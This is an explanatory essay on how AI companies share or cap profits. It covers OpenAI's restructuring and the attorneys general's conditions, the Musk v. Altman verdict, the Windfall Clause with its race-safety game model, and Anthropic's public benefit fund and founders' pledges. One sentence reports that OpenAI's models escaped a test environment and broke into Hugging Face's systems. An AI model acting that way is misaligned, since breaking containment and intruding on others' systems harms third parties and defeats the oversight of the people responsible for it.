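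That interest would have ended once they had received their own full amounts. The residual began at that point, and the nonprofit would then have most needed an ally. Exchanging all the claims for ordinary shares ended the interest earlier, because every capped holder could then share in profits beyond the old caps.

Investors now hold shares in a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2025), a follow-up to the April letter from the same campaign, points out that under Delaware law only significant shareholders can sue to enforce such a company's stated purpose. No reported case shows a shareholder ever doing so. The OpenAI Foundation is itself a large shareholder, but almost the same people run it and the company.

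Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that shareholders could use this power against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares must support the removal for it to pass. If dilution cuts the Foundation's stake to 20%, this falls to 83%.

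### The attorneys general

A charity has no owners to sue its directors, so state law gives that job mainly to the attorney general. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

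A state attorney general can use this power to stop a deal. The April letter cites a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to prevent a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court thought even a premium price for control would be inadequate.

Attorneys general gain nothing financially from removing a cap, but they have other interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters there.

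Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and in late October 2025 both agreed not to object to the exchange, subject to conditions.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. |
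| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. |
| Directors | Most of the company's directors must be independent. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker voting rights or a move out of the state. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. |

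California's memorandum does not limit investors' returns, protect the Foundation's percentage of the company from dilution, or require notice before the Foundation sells ordinary shares or gives up its warrant. Delaware's announcement contains no such protection either, and Not For Private Gain (2026) lists none in its point-by-point account of both states' conditions.

Only one clause of the memorandum deals with the price of the exchange. In it, California agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings also named fair financial treatment as an aim of her review. The states therefore considered the price before the exchange but set no continuing rule about the money.

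If OpenAI gave California false or incomplete information, the attorney general could argue that the promise not to object no longer applies. But if the information was accurate and complete, and the exchange turns out to be a bad bargain for the nonprofit because OpenAI earns trillions, the memorandum gives the nonprofit no right to more.

The notice requirement is also weaker than a right of consent, because the attorney general cannot veto a change simply by refusing to sign. It gives California three weeks to investigate, with experts paid for by the Foundation, and to go to court if necessary. Still, the memorandum is harder to undo than the caps were, because neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end it without the other's written consent.

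### The first year under the conditions

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second separate director. The other separate director is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year assessment by critics from October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

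Some evidence suggests that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation still had no chief executive, and OpenAI had not yet published its first annual mission report, which was due soon.

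The group also rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. That accident was serious, but it does not prove that directors put profit first. Both reviews come from critics, and on many points OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to judge. This is a problem for enforcement because, although the attorneys general may know more, their meetings with OpenAI are private.

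*OpenAI Report Card* also lists contracts with companies in which OpenAI's leaders own stakes. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held equity. A profit cap would not have limited any gain they made from the contract, because payments to suppliers are costs, not distributions. The price may have been fair, but anyone enforcing a cap would need to examine such contracts as well as the payouts.

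### Donors and Musk v. Altman

Donors usually cannot sue a charity over how it uses their gifts, and must leave that to the attorney general. In California, a private person can ask to sue on the state's behalf as a "relator". Musk asked, and the attorney general's office refused in April 2025.

He was already suing in his own name, arguing that his $38 million in gifts had created a charitable trust he could enforce. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. In January 2026 his side put the wrongful gains at $79 billion to $134 billion, 2,000 to 3,500 times what he had given. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) gives a later figure of $150 billion. According to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*, Musk wanted the money to go to the nonprofit and asked the court to remove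 Altman and Brockman and unwind the restructuring.

Unwinding the October 2025 exchange would presumably have restored the caps, but Musk was poorly placed to defend them. He objected to OpenAI's entire shift towards profit, and his expert thought the capped claims were too generous to investors. He also owned a rival, xAI, and had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, an offer that OpenAI's lawyers called a sham. Few donors can afford such a lawsuit, and those who can may have business interests in the outcome.

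In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case continued, but offered an early trial. The states' agreements did not end the case. California's memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In January 2026 the judge refused summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because there were facts for a jury to consider. She did not decide whether Musk was right about them.

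In May 2026, the advisory jury found that the statute of limitations barred both Musk's charitable trust claim and his unjust enrichment claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jurors therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business counted against him.

devtake reports cut-off dates of 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022 for the three claims. The site makes mistakes elsewhere in its account, but these dates fit the court calendar. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024 and an amended complaint on 14 November 2024, so two of the dates are exactly three years earlier and the other is two. If they are right, Musk's time had started to run before Microsoft's third investment in January 2023.

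Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW's report on the verdict. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge told the lawyer she would dismiss an appeal "on the spot". She cannot have meant this literally, because an appeal would go to a higher court, the Ninth Circuit.

The verdict did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether the caps were too high, or whether the nonprofit received a fair price for giving up the residual. But it shows that a time limit of a few years for suing is poorly suited to a profit cap, because a cap that is too generous may cost the charity nothing for decades, until the company has paid out enough to reach it. By then, a donor who knew the terms from the start will probably have lost the right to sue. A lawsuit about the removal of the caps in 2025 could still be in time, but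 the donor would first have to prove that the gift created an enforceable trust.

### The public and the Not For Private Gain letter

Members of the public usually cannot sue over a charity's assets, even when the charity exists to benefit everyone. They can only urge an attorney general to act, as more than 30 experts and former employees did in the April 2025 letter. They asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and investors' profits capped, with everything above the caps going to benefit humanity. They also wanted the attorneys general to request OpenAI's internal estimates of those profits, and wanted directors and people with a special interest to be able to enforce the mission.

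OpenAI's first response to the letter did not mention the caps. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that a spokesperson said the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and would grow as the for-profit succeeded. The spokesperson also said the company would be a public benefit corporation like Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". The letter was mainly about control, though OpenAI's point about money was fair.

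On 5 May, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but drop the caps. In their follow-up letter a week later, the campaigners set the caps aside to focus on the directors' legal duties, though they still warned that removing the caps would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" to investors.

OpenAI defended the exchange more fully on 15 May, in its reply to a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. It argued that nobody was diverting charitable assets, because the nonprofit would receive a substantial equity stake in return for its old claims. It also rejected the petitioners' call to value the assets as if control were changing hands and to transfer them to independent charities.

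The final conditions came much closer to the campaigners' wishes on control than on money. The attorneys general may have had the same priorities anyway, so this does not prove that the letters worked. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan. It considered the financial terms a loss for the public unless the shares and warrant were worth about as much as the nonprofit's old claims. OpenAI had not disclosed enough for it to check whether they were.

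The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over its restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, has still kept pressing the state. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked Bonta to have the nonprofit's assets independently valued before OpenAI lists its shares.

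### Making a cap harder to remove

A company's contracts could require the consent of an outsider who gains nothing from the change, such as an independent trustee, before anyone can raise, remove or exchange a cap. Putting the cap in the certificate of incorporation would help unless the shareholders who want to remove it can amend the certificate by themselves. In their May 2025 letter, the campaigners proposed similar protection for OpenAI's mission, through either strong nonprofit powers that others could not dilute or an independent enforcement body.

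However, the outsider may block a change the charity needs. Suppose a residual will be worth $300 billion if the company survives and nothing if it fails. The company has a 50% chance of survival, which new funding would raise to 80%, but the investors insist on exchanging the residual for shares. Without the deal, the residual is worth $150 billion on average, so the outsider should accept only if the shares will be worth at least $187.5 billion when the company survives (0.8 × 187.5 = 150). An outsider who always refuses would sometimes hurt the charity, and one without good financial advice could not tell when to agree. Investors may also demand a higher cap at the start if they know it will be hard to change later.

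The residual could also go to a charity that does not control the company. As a party to the contract, the charity could sue over a broken cap without waiting for an attorney general, and its directors would not have to raise money for the company. LAist reported that critics of OpenAI's restructuring wanted an independent charity to receive the nonprofit's assets, and cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, as a precedent. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the health conversions of the 1990s turned nonprofits into for-profit companies and were subject to special laws on health facilities.

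An independent charity would have a strong reason to protect the residual, but also to oppose anything that reduced it. It might object when the company delayed a profitable model for safety, or demand distributions when the company wanted to spend the money on research. It could also sell the residual too cheaply to get money sooner, unless its own rules prevented this. Separating the money from control therefore protects the cap but does some harm to the mission.

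Publishing the terms is easier than either of these. Most of OpenAI's caps and amendments became public through leaks and the 2026 trial. If OpenAI had published them all, outsiders could have estimated the residual's value while the attorneys general were still reviewing the deal.

Publishing the terms would weaken the company's bargaining position, because each new investor could ask for the best terms anyone else had received. It would not give the public a right to sue, and it could make lawsuits by donors harder, since a donor who could have read the terms when they were published would struggle to claim years later that the company had hidden them.

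## Sharing tied to total profits: the Windfall Clause and other companies' pledges

A company can also promise to give away part of its total profits, without limiting what any particular investor can receive. Under one such proposal, the Windfall Clause, an AI company would sign a binding promise, long before its profits were very large, to donate a rising share of them once they reached a set fraction of world output. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined the idea in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded it into a full report with the same title. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, and OpenAI helped fund the report.

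### The brackets

The clause works much like an income tax with rising rates. Each year the company divides its whole group's total pre-tax profits by gross world product, the value of everything the world produced that year. The brackets below are the report's illustration, not a firm proposal. The dollar amounts assume a world output of $100 trillion, a round number somewhat below today's level.

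| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit in dollars | Donation from each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1 cent |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20 cents |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50 cents |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10.5% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company never ends up with less money by earning more.

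The thresholds are very high. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing company, Saudi Aramco, that had reached the second bracket, and none in history that had reached the third. The 1% rate roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity. Its main purpose is to give the company and the recipients practice before the sums become enormous, and to provide evidence that the company intended the promise to be binding.

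The thresholds are tied to world output and apply to each company separately, so the total owed also depends on how many companies share the market. Three companies that earn $900 billion apiece owe $8 billion each, or $24 billion in all, while a single company that earns the same $2.7 trillion owes $349 billion.

### Compared with an investor cap

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's profit caps |
|---|---|---|
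| What triggers payment | The company's profit in a single year | Distributions over the company's whole life |
| Who bears the cost | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Each holder, after reaching the cap |
| What owners keep of an extra dollar after the trigger | 99, 80 or 50 cents | Nothing |
| Effect of new investment | The brackets stay the same | Each new capped claim delays the residual |

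Because annual profits trigger the clause, the public would receive much less under it than under OpenAI's caps if a company earned its profits steadily. If a company earned and distributed $1 trillion a year for ten years, it would donate $90 billion under the illustrative brackets. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms with fixed caps, the nonprofit would have received about $9.7 trillion of the same $10 trillion.

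Shareholders still have an interest in running the company well, because they keep at least half of any cost saving before tax. They also have little reason to waste money to avoid donating. In the 20% bracket, spending $1 billion on a useless project would reduce the donation by $200 million but cost shareholders $800 million.

The clause counts profits even if the company keeps them, so holding on to cash would not postpone a donation, although it could postpone OpenAI's residual. A company could still reduce its profit by spending more on research.

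Signing could also make it harder to attract new investors, who would expect a lower return from a company that had signed than from an equally promising rival that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could donate shares instead of cash, then sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the donated ones. This would make it easier to raise money, but it would put more investors ahead of the charity, much as each new capped claim did at OpenAI.

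The report also considered a version of the clause modelled on OpenAI's caps. This version would address inequality among individuals more directly, since very large profits might otherwise go to a few lucky shareholders. However, it would create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend.

### The legal basis

Directors of a company registered in Delaware, as many large American corporations are, must act in its interests and cannot simply give its money away. Delaware courts allow reasonable donations that could benefit the company, for example by creating goodwill. They use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. A large payment under the clause could exceed that limit.

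O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for such a small company, but in 2005 such a gain was very unlikely.

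*The Windfall Clause* estimates the clause's cost using an example set in 2060, with amounts in 2010 dollars. A company that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion would owe $488 billion. The paper assumes that a company signing in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing that sum every year from 2060 onwards. At a 10% discount rate, it puts the present value of the cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. However, it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.

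That correction matters less than the probability and date of a windfall. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same sums from 15 years after signing, the present cost would be about $129 billion, and directors would struggle to justify spending that much on goodwill. The legal argument is therefore strongest while a windfall still looks remote. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because companies would also become less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

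Public benefit corporations have more freedom here than ordinary companies. Their boards would not have to justify a donation entirely by what the company might gain from it, because they have the "legal latitude" that Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes.

The promise must also be enforceable. American courts have traditionally favoured pledges to charity, though California and New York require that someone has acted in reliance on the pledge. The clause could avoid this requirement by giving the recipient duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's gifts, which would make the pledge an ordinary contract. The recipient, which the report calls a distributor, could then sue for the money.

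### Objections and replies

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have good reason to avoid paying, perhaps by moving its profits to a subsidiary or distributing them as dividends before the donation fell due. O'Keefe and colleagues argue convincingly that the clause can bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, and that company law restricts dividends that would leave existing obligations unpaid.

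*The Windfall Clause* is less convincing about a company that sells its AI to a buyer that has not signed. The paper points out that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would lose by accepting less than the AI was worth. This assumes that the sale price would fall in the same brackets as the later profits. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a technology has a 1% chance of producing a $5 trillion profit in one year, and otherwise produces nothing. A buyer might pay $50 billion for it, and the seller would owe nothing because that sum is in the lowest bracket. If the seller had kept the technology, its expected donation would have been about $8 billion. To prevent this loss, the clause would have to forbid such early sales or require the buyer to sign as well.

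Companies might also refuse to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to benefit from goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will tax or seize their profits. These benefits would begin at once, long before any large payments were due. As evidence on recruitment, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI researchers with very large offers from rival laboratories may be harder to attract. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that investors might prefer companies that had not signed, and that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

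Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because a company with profits above 1% of world output would be one of the world's most powerful organisations. It might outspend any opponent in court or put pressure on judges and lawmakers. The report suggests choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that could help the company win the case. These measures would help only if courts could still make the company obey their rulings.

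Even a functioning court might not provide much protection. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, considers what would happen in England if a company broke the agreement before its profits arrived, for example by licensing its technology to an outsider. The court would have to estimate the distributor's loss, and a judge who regarded a windfall as "remote speculation" would award nothing for it. Nor would the court undo a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith.

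Breaking the agreement could therefore be cheaper than keeping it. If a company owed $488 billion and thought there was a 50% chance that a court would make it pay, refusing would have an expected cost of $244 billion plus legal fees. The post recommends letting a panel of experts set the damages, though it predicts that companies will press for sceptics on the panel. It also recommends promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. The problem would be smaller once the company had published its profits, because the amount owed could then be calculated from them.

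The distributor would also have to decide how to spend sums that could exceed many governments' budgets. The report leaves this largely open, but says the money should do as much good as possible and people around the world should have some say, perhaps through elections, intergovernmental organisations or a right to challenge decisions in court. These aims can conflict, because the most effective use of the money may not be the one most people would choose.

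Some critics would prefer to tax the profits and let elected governments spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation has advantages, including greater legitimacy, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they doubt that such a tax is politically feasible, and a national tax would mostly benefit one country's citizens. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the clause as a middle way between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which may not be enough to deal with monopoly profits. Under the clause, however, the company shares only money and keeps control of the AI.

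### Could the clause make a race safer?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used game theory to study whether sharing the winner's profits would make companies more careful. They adapted an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, several companies compete to build an AI that would transform society. Each has a capability, the speed it could reach without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every company receives 0. Otherwise the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*. The value *e* measures how much companies mind losing to a rival, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad for them as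 a disaster.

If the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *L*, the leader's best safety level is *L* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is only slightly ahead cannot be very careful without losing the race. If *L* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that the winner must donate a share *t* of its prize. Let *d* measure how much companies dislike the donation. At *d* = 0, they value donated money as highly as money they keep, and at *d* = 1 they get no more from it than from a disaster. If there is no disaster, the payoffs become:

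- Winner: 1 − *td*
- Each loser: (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)

The difference between winning and losing falls from *e* to (1 − *t*)*e*, because everyone gets the same benefit from the donated part. The leader has less to lose by slowing down, so it chooses a safety level of *L*(1 − *td*) / ((1 − *t*)*e*), again capped at 1. The table shows the effect in the same example when *d* is 0.2.

| Share donated | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's average payoff | Rival's average payoff |
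|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its average payoff by promising to give away most of its prize, since without the promise it would probably lose everything in a disaster. A donation of about 65% is enough to make the race completely safe. Donating more leaves the leader with less and no safer, so it would rather donate less than everything, but it would still prefer a promise to donate everything to no promise.

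The clause takes effect only if every company signs, so each one compares a race in which all have signed with a race in which none has. Bova and colleagues first assumed that companies had to decide before they knew who was ahead. In a typical race between two companies, both gained from pledging the whole prize if *d* was at most about 0.4. The limit rose, giving companies more reason to join, under conditions that made the race more dangerous: more competitors, companies that minded losing more, or capabilities that were likely to be closer together.

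If companies decide after learning one another's capabilities, the limit is 1 / (1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety level without a clause, or about 0.71 in the example. Bova and colleagues concluded that companies would rarely want to abandon a clause they had signed earlier. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, because it gains nothing from the clause and loses the value of what it donates.

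These results depend heavily on companies caring about what the donations achieve. A company that cares only about its own profit gets nothing from either a donation or a disaster, so its *d* is 1. The clause then reduces its payoff without affecting its choice of safety, so it will not sign. The model therefore gives little reason to expect that purely financial investors can be persuaded, though it may apply to founders who want their technology to benefit the public.

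The size of the pledge matters just as much. Under the report's brackets, a company whose profits equal 2% of world output would donate only about a tenth of them. In the example above, donating a tenth of the prize raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%. The model therefore supports a far larger donation than the brackets require.

It also assumes that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts all companies equally, and that the winner pays what it promised. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The companies must also agree about the danger, because a leader that wrongly believed its AI was safe would see little reason to give up any of its profits.

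### Anthropic's stock fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised stock instead of a share of its profits. It went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Its charitable commitments do not cap what investors can earn, and some are much more binding than others, as the table shows. The employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates, converted to the $83 share price.

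| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but owns the fund |
| Further shares for the fund | Depends on growth | At the board's discretion |
| Employees' donations | $20 billion | Pledges by individual employees |
| Anthropic's match of those donations | $46 billion | Set out in plan documents filed with the securities regulator |
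| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

The fund received 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first addition could come when the share price reaches about $124.50.

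The effect of very large growth depends on how Anthropic measures these increases. If each 50% is measured from the previous milestone, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions and bring the total contributed to 15% of the company. If each is measured as 50% of the original baseline, the same rise would allow 18 additions, for a total of 41%. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the milestones.

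O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a similar variant of their clause, which gives a charity shares when the company passes a threshold. They thought market value an especially promising measure because managers cannot easily push it down without upsetting shareholders. A threshold based on market value can also provide money much earlier than one based on profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, far below the level at which the illustrative brackets would require any donation, while the fund already holds stock worth tens of billions.

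The Windfall Clause would be a contract with an outside recipient that could sue for payment, whereas Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic stock for lobbying or political donations. When it announced the plan in October 2026, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A month later, Anthropic still had no timetable for payments.

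About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Much of this money will take time to reach working charities, because most holders cannot sell or give away their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, and employees can put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

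The largest amount comes from the seven founders, who have said they will give away 80% of their personal stakes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each holds about 240 million shares, which fits the $112 billion estimate. In its securities filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the recipients, amounts or dates. Anthropic has said that the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The founders' pledges account for about 8 percentage points of that, so a large part of the total is not legally binding.

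The founders also have considerable power over the company's own promises. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of stock. In his reading, they and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. The people whose personal pledges are revocable will therefore have strong influence over whether the fund receives more shares.

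Companies sometimes keep promises that nobody could enforce. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it said it intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation in some form, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Anthropic's founders have promised a far larger share of their own wealth, but under the terms in the filing they can change their minds at any time before giving it.
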